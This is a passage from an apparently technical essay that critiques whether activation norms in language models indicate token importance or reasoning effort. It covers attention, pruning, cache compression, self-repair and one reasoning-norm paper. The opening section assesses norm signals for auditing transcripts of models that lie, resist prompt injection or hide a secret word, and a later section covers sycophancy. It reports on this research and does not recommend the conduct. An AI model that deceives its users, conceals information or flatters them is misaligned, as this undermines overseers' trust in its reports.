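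AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but an auditor who can read only one explanation depends on the top-ranked token. For Gemma-3-12B on Tensor Trust, the relative norm was the best single signal, yet the token it ranked first had a relevant explanation in only 6.5% of transcripts. A randomly chosen token would have had one in 84.9%.

The likely reason is that the longest vector in a transcript is usually a massive-activation spike on the first token or a delimiter. Its direction is nearly the same in every text, so it gives the verbalizer almost nothing specific to describe. Torrielli and colleagues confirmed this pattern for other signals. In both Liars' Bench combinations and three of the four taboo models, the best single signal ranked a spike first in every transcript, and the spike's explanation was never relevant. Combining two signals often ranked a non-spike token first.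 In three taboo models, this raised the share of top-ranked tokens with relevant explanations from zero to between 59% and 77%.

Ranking one token with an irrelevant explanation above all others in each transcript hardly affects the AUROC. The Tensor Trust transcripts for Gemma-3-12B average about 350 tokens, of which about 53 have irrelevant explanations, so one such error lowers the AUROC by at most 1/53, or about 0.02.

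Another weakness of the 0.719 score is that it pools tokens from all transcripts. When Torrielli and colleagues calculated an AUROC within each transcript and averaged the results, the same signal scored 0.523. Most of the signal's apparent success in this combination therefore came from differences between transcripts, which don't help to choose a token within one.

### Relevance of an explanation is not causal effect

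The study measures whether the text a verbalizer produces from a state is about the threat, not how altering that state would affect the model's answer. These can differ because a state may contain readable information that the model never uses, or that it also holds elsewhere, and a state with a large effect on the answer may get a vague explanation.

The taboo models show that readable information can spread across many token positions. In the Llama version, explanations named the secret word at 21% of positions in the user message and 15% of positions in the reply. The model probably does not need all of those copies to give its hint. The verbalizer also receives the vector whose norm is being tested, so a correlation could reflect how well the verbalizer handles vectors of different lengths. The labels also come from a single judge.

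### Comparing tokens of the same kind

To find out whether norm predicts causal importance beyond these differences, a study should compare tokens of the same type, at similar positions, in the same chat role and at the same layer. Even if names have larger norms and larger effects than articles such as "the", norm may not predict which names have larger effects.

The strictest way to match tokens is to compare occurrences of the same word, which holds frequency, part of speech and input embedding fixed. A researcher could collect several hundred occurrences of "Canada" in user messages, group them by position, ablate the state at each one and check whether ablating states with larger norms has larger effects. Each state should be replaced with the average state for that word in the same role and layer, and the analysis should control for the length of the change.

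In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop is not comparable to the second, so a study has to match tokens by order of occurrence as well, or leave out every token with massive activations. Template markers occur at only a few fixed places, so they have to be compared across conversations at the same place in the template. Other tokens are better compared within a transcript where possible, because of the gap between 0.719 and 0.523.

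The within-structure comparison by Torrielli and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it still groups a comma with a name if both occur in the same part of a user message, and it measures relevance as its outcome. The same objection applies to connectives among high-norm tokens in reasoning text, which should be compared with the same connectives elsewhere.

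## Norms weighted by what reads them

Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects if the weights applied to them stretch one and shrink the other almost to zero. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 5 and the second by 0.01. It maps (1, 0) to a vector of length 5 and (0, 100) to a vector of length 1. A norm measured after the matrix is therefore a better guide to the next step of the computation than one measured before it. In attention and in pruning, a norm combined with the weights has an exact local meaning that the raw norm lacks.

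### Attention weight times value norm

People often treat an attention weight as the amount that one token contributes to another. Kobayashi and others objected in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that the weight multiplies a vector, which can be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, restate the argument. In one attention head, the contribution of token j to the output at token i is

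F_i(x_j) = α_ij (x_j W_V) W_O

where x_j is the head's input at token j, α_ij is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Adding up these contributions over all j gives the head's write exactly, apart from a constant bias. The size of one contribution is

|F_i(x_j)| = α_ij |x_j W_V W_O|

so a token with an attention weight of 0.8 and a transformed value vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 6 contributes 0.6.

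The best-known finding of the 2020 paper is that BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a sentence or passage, adds little to the output even though many heads put a lot of attention on it. It adds little because its transformed value vector is very short. Attention sinks in later models often have small value vectors too.

Removing a token that contributes little can still have a large effect, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a separator whose transformed value is zero, so the separator contributes nothing. Removing it from the attention calculation makes the weights on all the other tokens ten times as large, and the head's output grows by the same factor. The product α|xW_VW_O| measures what a token adds while the attention pattern stays fixed, so it doesn't capture how the token reduces the weights on other tokens.

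Contributions can also cancel. Two tokens that contribute vectors of length 5 in opposite directions each look important, but together they add nothing.

### Cancellation inside a layer

The 2020 method stopped at the attention block, because a feed-forward block is nonlinear and doesn't simply pass on a sum of contributions. To extend it, Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. Take one neuron with activation function g, where g(0) = 0. Several tokens contribute amounts a₁, a₂ and so on to its input, and these add up to S. Integrating the slope of g along a straight line from zero to the actual input assigns token j the share

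a_j · g(S) / S

The activation function ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron's input, the sum is positive, so both contributions keep their values. If they contribute 3 and −4, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero and both contributions become zero. A feed-forward block can therefore amplify or delete what the attention block brought in from other tokens, even though it works on one token at a time.

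The researchers applied this to eleven BERT-type models, GPT-2 and a small OPT model. For each step in a layer, they mapped how much every token contributes to every other, measured by norm. They scored the change between two maps as one minus their rank correlation. On Wikipedia text, feed-forward blocks changed the map by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while normalisation changed it by 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. The pairs that the feed-forward blocks amplified most were often pieces of the same word or words that form a fixed expression.

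Much of this change disappeared once the model added the feed-forward output to the residual stream and normalised the sum. One reason is that the residual vector was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output in most layers, so it dominated the sum. The other is that the normalisation gains tended to be small in the few coordinates where the feed-forward output had very large values. When the researchers ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains, the feed-forward block's average effect on the map fell to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2.

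The norm of the feed-forward output therefore comes largely from coordinates that the next step shrinks. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this cancellation makes some of the processing redundant. They compared maps and did not ablate anything, so the effect on predictions is unknown.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, follow each input token's contribution through every layer to the logits. They keep the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and replace each neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the actual input. Everything is then linear, and the logits z split exactly into one vector per input token plus a bias:

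z = z₁ + z₂ + … + b

A token's importance is the fall in the log probability of the actual next word when they subtract that token's vector from the logits.

In OPT-125M, this score correlated only weakly with attention weights and with gradient norms, across more than 160 million data points in the larger of two text collections. Gradient norms have a known problem: they approach zero for every token when the model is nearly certain of the next word, even if that certainty depends heavily on the context. The score was related mainly to how often words occur together, and less to grammatical links or shared reference.

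Oh and Schuler describe the subtraction as an ablation, but they don't rerun the model. If the token were missing, the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the active neurons would all change. Their decomposition takes full account of the weights that read a token's vector, but it doesn't measure the causal effect of intervening and rerunning the model.

### The Wanda score

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. The traditional rule removes the weights with the smallest magnitude. Wanda, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues proposed in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), also takes account of the inputs that each weight multiplies. Its score for the weight that connects input j to output i is

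score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of input coordinate j on a sample of text, the calibration tokens.

This score is the exact change in the layer's output when one weight is removed. The layer computes

y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n

Setting W_ij to zero changes y_i by −W_ij x_j. Over T calibration tokens, the changes form the list −W_ij x_j(1), …, −W_ij x_j(T), and its length is

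√(W_ij² x_j(1)² + … + W_ij² x_j(T)²) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

W_ij affects only one output of the layer. A weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 50 scores 0.1 × 50 = 5, and a weight of 1 whose input has norm 2 scores 1 × 2 = 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1 first, although removing it changes the output 2.5 times as much as removing the weight of 1.

In the original tests, removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B by magnitude raised WikiText perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29. Removing half with Wanda raised it to only 7.26, about the same as SparseGPT (7.22), a slower method that also adjusts the remaining weights. These results are three years old and concern an early model, but they show that using the input norm along with weight size gave a much better choice of which weights to remove.

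However, ‖X_j‖ measures the size of one coordinate across many tokens, whereas a token's activation norm covers all the coordinates of that token. In addition, normalisation removes the length of each token's vector before any matrix reads it from the residual stream. Wanda's success is therefore no evidence that tokens with long residual vectors matter more.

Massive activations can still affect the score through a single coordinate. In the LLaMA2-13B example from earlier, the largest value on the first token was still about 61 after division by the root-mean-square size. If the same coordinate had values of about 1 on the other 2,047 tokens of a calibration text, its norm would be about 76 instead of 45. One token, whose vector is nearly the same in every text, would raise the score of every weight that reads this coordinate by two thirds. (This leaves out the learned gains, which may shrink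 the coordinate.)

The score is also exact only when a single weight is removed. Suppose two weights that feed the same output both score 5. Removing both changes the output by 10 if their effects always have the same sign and size, by about 7.1 if the effects are perpendicular over the calibration tokens, and by 0 if they always cancel. Pruning half of a matrix removes thousands of weights from each output, so these interactions can matter a lot.

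### Short keys and the cache

For attention keys, a smaller norm predicts more influence. When a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. In *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that keys with a low norm usually receive high attention, so they kept the tokens with the lowest-norm keys and discarded the rest.

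This rule is attractive because it needs only the keys. A method based on attention weights has to store or recompute those weights, which fast implementations of attention normally avoid. Devoto and colleagues reported that they could halve the cache without losing accuracy in language modelling and in tests of finding a fact in a long text. They reported that they could remove 90% of it in an easier test, retrieving a passkey from irrelevant text.

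The formula for attention scores shows how the sign can reverse. Before the softmax step that turns scores into weights, the score of a key k for a query q is

q·k / √d = |q| |k| cos θ / √d

where d is the dimension of the head and θ is the angle between the two vectors. If the cosine is positive, a longer key gets a higher score, but if it is negative, a longer key gets a lower one. Suppose |q|/√d is 1 and two keys both have a cosine of −0.3 with the query. A key of length 20 scores −6 and a key of length 5 scores −1.5. Softmax depends on the exponentials of the scores, so the short key gets e^4.5, or about 90, times as much attention. With a cosine of +0.3, the long key would have the same advantage.

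A low key norm is therefore a useful signal only in heads where most keys point away from typical queries. A model with the same keys but different queries could have the opposite relationship.

Attention sinks may also account for part of the correlation. A few tokens with short keys and very high attention could produce a strong overall relationship even if norm hardly predicted attention among the remaining tokens. Testing this would require repeating the analysis without sinks and comparing the norm rule with a simple one that keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Retrieving many separate facts would also be a harder test than finding a single passkey, which requires very little of the text.

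A token can receive high attention and still contribute little, as BERT's separators do. But it may be right for a cache to keep a token that contributes almost nothing, because discarding an attention sink forces each head to redistribute the attention that the sink absorbed.

### Head norms over time

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranks attention heads by how their norms vary together while the model writes an answer, rather than by how large their outputs are. It then tests the ranking by ablation.

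They gave models ten questions from GSM8K and recorded the norm of every head's output at each generated token. They standardised each head's series of norms to remove differences in scale. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how well the two norms at one token predict the two at the next.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues divided this information into several kinds. Information is redundant if each head provides it on its own, and synergistic if it takes both heads. For example, whether two coin tosses match is synergistic information, because you have to see both coins to know. To score a head, they took the synergistic information that stays synergistic at the next token, subtracted the redundant information that stays redundant, and averaged the result over the head's pairs with all other heads. They call high-scoring heads composition-oriented and low-scoring ones preservation-oriented.

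Multiplying one head's output by ten would not change its score, because standardising removes the factor. The ablations therefore can't show that heads with larger norms matter more.

For the ablations, the researchers set the output weights of more and more heads to zero and measured accuracy on GSM8K. They removed composition-oriented heads first, preservation-oriented heads first, or heads in random order. In Gemma3-12B-IT, three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, removing composition-oriented heads first lowered accuracy more than removing preservation-oriented heads first, and usually more than random removal. The paper describes a performance crash of "up to 400 percent", but accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the usable result is the ranking of the three removal orders.

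Even this order may simply reflect which layers the heads are in. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the composition-oriented heads are concentrated in layers 11 to 23, while random removal takes heads from nearly all layers. If heads in the middle layers matter more for arithmetic regardless of their scores, removing composition-oriented heads first will do more damage. Removing random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. It would also help to compare the ranking with one based on average norm, because setting weights to zero makes a bigger change when a head normally writes a longer vector.

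The researchers recorded the norm before the head's output matrix W_O, so it doesn't measure how much the head adds to the residual stream. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, addresses this problem by replacing one head's output with its value from an altered input and measuring the change in the combined output of all heads. It excludes heads that cause almost no change, because some contribute very little after W_O. This is a better filter than the norm before W_O, but it still measures a local change.

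Zhang, Shen and colleagues also calculate what they call the energy consumption of a layer:

E = (|x_l| / |x_{l−1}|) · (1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the states before and after the layer. It is highest in the middle layers, and they compare it with the glucose that brain regions use. A layer that only lengthens the state has an E of zero, so this measure at least avoids mistaking norm growth for work. But it measures a change in a vector, not a cost. Every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base has the same structure and carries out the same number of multiplications for a given token.

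### Later blocks can ignore or hide a local change

A large change in one block's output may have little effect on the answer because later blocks hardly use the part that changed. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in a Gemma-2 model. A linear classifier could separate the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards. They were most distinct at layer 18, but removing the directions that distinguish them there hardly changed the model's output. The same intervention did about 80 times as much damage at layer 22 for one kind and at layer 26 for another.

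Jain and colleagues found that removing the sycophancy directions did at most 7% of the damage done by zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for one kind of sycophancy, 86% for another and 40% for the third. The directions were enough to produce much of the behaviour but not necessary for it. One reason may be that the ablation affected only the last token, so later layers could still get the information from earlier tokens.

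Later parts of the model can also respond to an ablation in a way that offsets it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common this is. They define a head's direct effect as the amount that its write adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the final normalisation held fixed. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would remove this amount. Self-repair is the difference:

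self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in many later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models when they replaced heads' outputs with those from unrelated text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the ablation even improved the prediction. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect did not clearly correlate with the damage from ablating them.

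Some of this repair requires no response from any later attention or feed-forward block. Let S be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the state before the ablation, and S′ the factor afterwards. Then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the correct logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the length of the final state offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

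Scaling the whole final state would not change the prediction. But ablating one write leaves the others at full length, and normalization then divides them by a smaller number, so they count for more. The size of this effect depends on the angle between the write and the rest of the state. Removing a write of length 2 that points along a state of length 100 scales up the other writes by a factor of about 1.02, but if the write is at right angles to the rest of the state, the factor is only 1.0002.

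For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda checked the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 98.75% with the mean, and 100% with zeros. Across many layers and models, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication.

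Feed-forward neurons also help make up for an ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the input that made the neuron subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In more than 40% of the cases examined in LLaMA-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different prompts involved different neurons. For the Pythia-160M head on which Rushing and Nanda tested this, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

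Compensation makes it hard to check a norm-based score against ablation. Removing a head may have almost no effect even if the head writes a long vector that strongly favours the right answer. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is unclear whether to call such a head irrelevant or important but replaceable. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the norm most, or freezing the normalisation factors during the experiment. Freezing them gives a better estimate of the head's own contribution, but ordinary ablation is more informative about how the model would behave without the head.

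## Norm as a signal of reasoning effort

A standard transformer does no more arithmetic for a hard token than for an easy one, because every token passes through the same layers, whether the next word is the answer to a contest problem or the "York" in "New York". Attention takes more computation when there are more earlier tokens, but that depends on the token's position, not on its difficulty. So if a large norm indicates heavy computational load, "load" must mean something other than the number of operations per token.

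It could mean several things:

- The total computation for a whole answer. This grows with every token the model writes, so the simplest measure is the length of the answer.
- The depth at which a prediction settles. If the model's best guess stops changing at layer 10 of 36, the other 26 layers did little for that token.
- The amount by which the blocks change the state, such as the angle through which it turns.
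- The difficulty of the problem, for people or for the model.

A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, it may write a long answer to an easy question, or settle early on a wrong answer to a hard one.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* makes the most detailed case that activation norm measures reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues use the term "reasoning intensity" without giving it a single meaning. They compare the norm with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, uncertainty about the next token, the presence of written-out reasoning, and benchmark difficulty.

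### Reasoning features and the late-layer rise

To find features linked to reasoning, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer on states from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The model answered each question twice, once with written-out reasoning and once directly. For each feature they calculated

Δz = average activation on reasoning tokens − average activation on direct-answer tokens

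and they called the features with the highest Δz in each layer reasoning features.

They argue that this isolates reasoning because both answers concern the same question. But written-out reasoning is also longer, comments on its own steps, and uses many more words like "so" and "wait". A feature for informal narration, or for being far into a long answer, would also have a high Δz. Measuring the same features on long explanatory text that solves no problem would help separate these possibilities.

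For their plots, Zhang and colleagues scored each layer by dividing the average activation of its top five reasoning features by the average activation of the same features on direct answers. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this score stays fairly low through the first three quarters of the layers, then rises sharply. The average norm follows nearly the same curve. In two Llama models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, both curves rise only in the last few layers.

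A steep rise in norm in the last layers may have nothing to do with reasoning. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text, including web pages, code and encyclopedia articles. For every layer, they trained a linear map to predict the next token from the state, then tracked how the directions the map reads change with depth. They found three phases. In the last, which covers 21.2% of the layers on average, the blocks write large updates in a few directions and turn the state towards the output direction of the predicted token.

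This is close to the last quarter, where Zhang and colleagues see the norm surge. If models write their chosen token with long vectors on any text, we would expect a late surge during reasoning too. But that wouldn't explain why reasoning answers have larger norms than direct ones, so that difference needs separate evidence.

### A correlation that depth could produce

Zhang and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two sets of values instead of the values themselves:

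| Model | Norm and reasoning features | Norm and final output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.865 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.876 | 0.667 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.841 | 0.521 |

The correlations in the first column run across all layers. Since the norm and the feature activations both rise with depth, they would correlate even if they had no other connection. The usual way to check is a partial correlation, which removes the part that a third variable can explain. For norm x, feature activation y and depth d, it is

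r = (r_xy − r_xd · r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

If the norm and the features each had a correlation of 0.93 with depth, depth alone would produce a correlation of 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 between them, which is the value for Qwen3-1.7B. The partial correlation controlling for depth would then be zero. The paper doesn't give correlations with depth, but its curves make values of this size plausible.

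Norm and SAE feature activations may also be linked by arithmetic alone. An SAE rebuilds a state as a sum of unit vectors weighted by the feature activations. If these vectors are nearly perpendicular, the squared weights add up to roughly the squared norm, so a state with twice the norm needs weights about twice as large overall. If the correlations use raw activations, they partly reflect this scaling. Dividing by the activation on direct answers, as in the plots, largely removes this effect but not the shared trend with depth.

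Zhang and colleagues point out that other layer statistics correlate less well with the reasoning features than the norm does. The entropy of the prediction that each layer would make if it were the last has a correlation between −0.62 and −0.72 in all four models. This is weaker than the norm's correlation but quite consistent, as expected if predictions become sharper with depth. As the paper defines it, this entropy also depends on the norm, because the formula has no normalisation step. Multiplying the state by 2 would double every logit and lower the entropy. A second comparison statistic, the entropy of the state's coordinates after a softmax, depends on the norm in the same way. Both are partly measures of the norm with the sign reversed, so they are poor baselines to compare it with.

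As a robustness check, Zhang and colleagues changed the SAE's size, training time and sparsity, and report that the late-layer rise in the norm stayed the same. This check has a similar problem, because the norm comes from the language model and would be identical without any SAE.

A more informative test would compare tokens within one layer to see whether those with larger norms also have more active reasoning features. It would have to control for token type and position, and it should divide each activation vector by its norm so that vectors with larger norms don't automatically get higher scores.

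### Output entropy

Final output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its correlation with norm is harder to dismiss because each token has only one final entropy value, which can't rise with depth. The correlation must therefore come from differences between tokens. Zhang and colleagues found correlations between 0.52 and 0.67 using the last quarter of the layers. Squaring these shows that the two orderings share 27% to 44% of their variation.

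They take high entropy as a sign of a critical step, where several continuations compete. This is sometimes true, but the continuations may differ only in wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a small Qwen2.5 model. On a question of opinion, the model spread its probability over many phrasings of the same view, so entropy over tokens would overstate its uncertainty. On a maths question, its sampled answers agreed on the same wrong result although its internal state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty, so agreement between answers would understate its uncertainty.

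Token type could also produce the correlation between norm and entropy. Many words can follow "but" or "if", so entropy is often high after them, even in text that involves little reasoning. If such words also have large activation norms in late layers, norm and entropy will correlate wherever these words occur.

### Reasoning answers, direct answers and connectives

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer directly and found larger norms in the reasoning answers. They show this token by token at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B and layer by layer in Qwen3-4B, and the gap widens in later layers and at later tokens. Reasoning answers are longer, but this doesn't automatically inflate the norms, because they aren't totals.

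Length can still matter indirectly, because a direct answer may contain little more than a fixed phrase and a letter, while a reasoning answer contains hundreds of ordinary words at later positions. Since the comparison doesn't control for these differences, it supports the claim that the model is in a different state when it writes out its reasoning, but not that the larger norm comes from reasoning rather than vocabulary, style or position.

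Zhang and colleagues use word clouds to show what kind of token has a large norm. In layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, the prominent words include "can", "might" and "should". By layer 30, they are mostly connectives such as "if", "then", "but" and "not", which the researchers interpret as signs that the model is controlling the flow of its reasoning.

The size of each word in the cloud reflects its aggregated norm. If that means a sum over occurrences, a word can appear larger just because it is more common. Suppose "if" passes the threshold 500 times with an average norm of 200, and "polynomial" passes it 50 times with an average norm of 250. "If" gets a total of 100,000 and "polynomial" only 12,500, although "polynomial" has the higher average norm. Using the average per occurrence would avoid this.

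Connectives are common in this kind of text. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 "thinking tokens", such as "wait" and "but", per response across 6,023 responses. "Wait" alone made up 37% of them. The study also found that these words can cause models to check themselves repeatedly without moving on, and that models often reason more efficiently without them. So a "but" with a large norm may mark a useful change of direction, or it may be a needless word that makes the answer worse.

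In five example answers, Zhang and colleagues also highlight tokens with unusually large norms at the last layer. Many are connectives, and others are words specific to the problem, such as "array" and "program". The choice of layer is unfortunate because norms at the last layer can't affect the answer, though they could still be a by-product of something important in earlier layers.

In another comparison, peaks in the norm often coincide with peaks in two information-based scores for key reasoning tokens. Some norm peaks coincide with negative information gain instead, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may reflect trial and error. This could be right, but if both positive and negative information gain are taken as evidence that the norm signals reasoning effort, the comparison can't provide evidence against that claim.

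### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the norm bounds the activation of reasoning features. It concerns two average states at one layer. Call the average over all tokens of a reasoning answer h_think, and the average over a direct answer h_non. The main assumption is

h_think = h_base + h_reasoning

h_non = h_base + a small amount of noise

where h_base and h_reasoning are nearly perpendicular. The other assumptions are about the SAE. Its feature directions must be nearly perpendicular and of length 1, it must reconstruct states accurately, it must use separate features for the two parts, and the base features must be about equally active in both answers. Let

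Δ = |h_think|² − |h_non|²

Under these assumptions, the sum of Δz over the reasoning features lies roughly between

√(Δ − ε) and √k · √(Δ + ε)

where k is the number of reasoning features active on a token, and ε is an allowance for reconstruction error.

The paper gives measured values for the last quarter of the layers. The base part has a length of 186.1, the reasoning part has a length of 116.9, and the cosine between them is 0.057. This gives

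|h_think|² = 186.1² + 116.9² + 2 × 186.1 × 116.9 × 0.057 ≈ 50,779

so h_think has a length of 225.3, which is 21% more than h_base. If the noise is negligible, Δ is about 16,146 and √Δ is about 127.

The measured cosine supports the assumption that the parts are nearly perpendicular. The norm then rises by Pythagoras' theorem when a component is added, whether or not that component is related to reasoning. If a request to answer in French added a component of length 116.9 at the same angle, the average state would also have a length of 225.3. A larger norm therefore doesn't show which component was added.

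The label "reasoning" isn't an independent finding either. Apart from noise, h_reasoning is the difference between the two averages, so it includes every way the two texts differ. Zhang and colleagues report that their 668 selected features reproduce its direction with a cosine of 0.950, and that the top five alone reach 0.875. A few features therefore account for most of the difference, but some agreement was inevitable because the selected features were those that differed most between the two texts.

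The lower bound may also be empty. For each average state h, the paper's error allowance includes 2e|h| + 3e², where e is the length of the reconstruction error. It gives an average reconstruction error of 8.7%. If that is the length of the error relative to the state, e is about 19.6 for the reasoning average and 16.2 for the direct one:

ε ≈ (2 × 19.6 × 225.3 + 3 × 19.6²) + (2 × 16.2 × 186.1 + 3 × 16.2²) ≈ 16,800

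Here ε is larger than Δ, so Δ − ε is negative and the lower bound is uninformative. The paper's simplified conclusion requires ε to be much smaller than Δ. The calculation assumes the worst possible errors, and in practice they may mostly cancel. The relationship could therefore hold approximately, but these values don't guarantee it.

There is also a gap in the upper bound. An SAE may use only a few features on each token, but an average over many tokens includes every feature that was active on any of them. If five reasoning features are active on each token, and different tokens use different ones, all 668 may be active in the average. The factor √k is then √668, or about 26, instead of √5, or about 2.2. Ignoring ε, the sum of activations could be anywhere from about 127 to about 3,280. (The last step of the proof does use the full number of reasoning features, unlike the theorem as stated.)

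The theorem concerns the norm of the average state, while the plots show the average norm of individual states. By the identity that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira used for word types, the average squared norm equals the squared norm of the average state plus the variance of the states. If the squared norm of the average state were 16,146 higher for reasoning answers, but the variance were 16,146 higher for direct answers, the average squared norms would be equal. Reasoning answers could also have a larger average norm only because their states vary more. And since the theorem compares whole answers at a single layer, it doesn't justify treating a peak at one token as a critical step.

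### Harder benchmarks and longer answers

For Qwen3-8B at layer 35, the paper reports a value of about 2,080 on the AIME maths contest and about 265 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that norm is a "reliable runtime signal for computational load", which a system could use to allocate extra computation.

These values are totals. For each answer, Zhang and colleagues added up the norms of all its tokens at that layer. They then averaged over answers and divided by 4,096 to make the plot easier to read. Dividing by a constant doesn't correct for length. If an answer has T tokens with an average norm of m, its total is

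S = T × m

An average norm of 680 on both benchmarks would give almost exactly the two reported totals if answers were 12,500 tokens long on AIME and 1,600 on BBH. The average norm might also differ between the benchmarks, but this can't be determined from the totals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher totals on hard tasks to longer reasoning chains.

The paper mixes totals with values per token, so it helps to keep them apart:

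| Result | What it measures | Does answer length inflate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm curves across layers | Average per token | No |
| Reasoning against direct answers | Per token or average per token | Not directly |
| Word clouds | Aggregate for each word | Yes, if frequent words add up |
| Benchmark comparison | Total over an answer | Yes |
| Last-layer norm divided by first-layer norm | Ratio | Mostly not |
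| Size and frequency of norm peaks | Per generated token | Not directly |

The summed norm of an answer depends mainly on the number of tokens. Longer answers take more computation, so the sum does track total computation, but so does a token count. To be useful, the sum would have to predict difficulty or total computation better than the token count does.

Zhang and colleagues also argue from the totals that a token norm that counts as high on grade-school maths may be low on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so no fixed cut-off can locate reasoning steps. This may be true, but a difference in totals doesn't show it, since two benchmarks could have the same norms on every token and very different totals.

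The ratio of last-layer to first-layer norm is better evidence that difficulty matters, because answer length largely cancels out in the ratio. It was highest for the two hard benchmarks, AIME and GPQA, and lowest for the two grade-school maths benchmarks, GSM8K and GSM-Plus. A random ordering of the six benchmarks would have a 1 in 90 chance of putting the two hard ones at the top and the two easy ones at the bottom.

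So the pattern is probably not a coincidence, but these benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. They also use different words and symbols, which affects the norm at the first layer. Since the gap between reasoning and direct answers widens at later tokens, long answers might also have a higher ratio just because more of their tokens come late. Comparing easy and hard problems from the same benchmark, at the same token positions, would be more convincing.

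A higher peak in the norm doesn't imply a harder problem. The largest peaks occurred on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, the easy maths benchmarks, while the more knowledge-based tasks had smaller but more frequent peaks. One possible explanation, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that maths involves a few decisive steps, whereas knowledge questions involve many small retrievals. They acknowledge that the norm is not a one-dimensional measure of reasoning and that its mechanism is still unclear.

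Length also complicates their method for choosing the best of several answers, which the paper defines in three different ways. The main text defines the score as a sum of norms over all tokens in the middle and late layers, which favours long answers. One appendix adds up the heights of peaks in the last third of the answer, and another describes the default as the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the count per token and the plain sum both scored 66.67% on AIME 2024, compared with an average of 60.00% without selection, a difference of two problems out of 30. Picking the longest or the shortest answer would be a useful baseline, since the score may in effect be selecting by length.

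### The cross-entropy explanation

Why would reasoning make vectors longer? Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from research on image classifiers. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss has to give the correct class a higher score than the others, and it can do so by making its internal vector longer. For a language model, the loss on the correct next token k is

L = −log p_k

and they give its gradient with respect to the state as

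Σ (p_j − 1[j = k]) e_j

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, e_j is the output vector for token j, and 1[j = k] is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. This gradient tends to be large when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that hard tokens receive large corrections throughout training, and that these corrections lengthen their states.

The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which removes the effect of the state's length. Suppose a vector puts the correct class 2 points ahead of its only competitor, giving it a probability of 88%. Without normalisation, doubling the vector would increase the lead to 4 points and the probability to 98%. In a language model with RMSNorm, doubling the final state leaves the probability at 88%.

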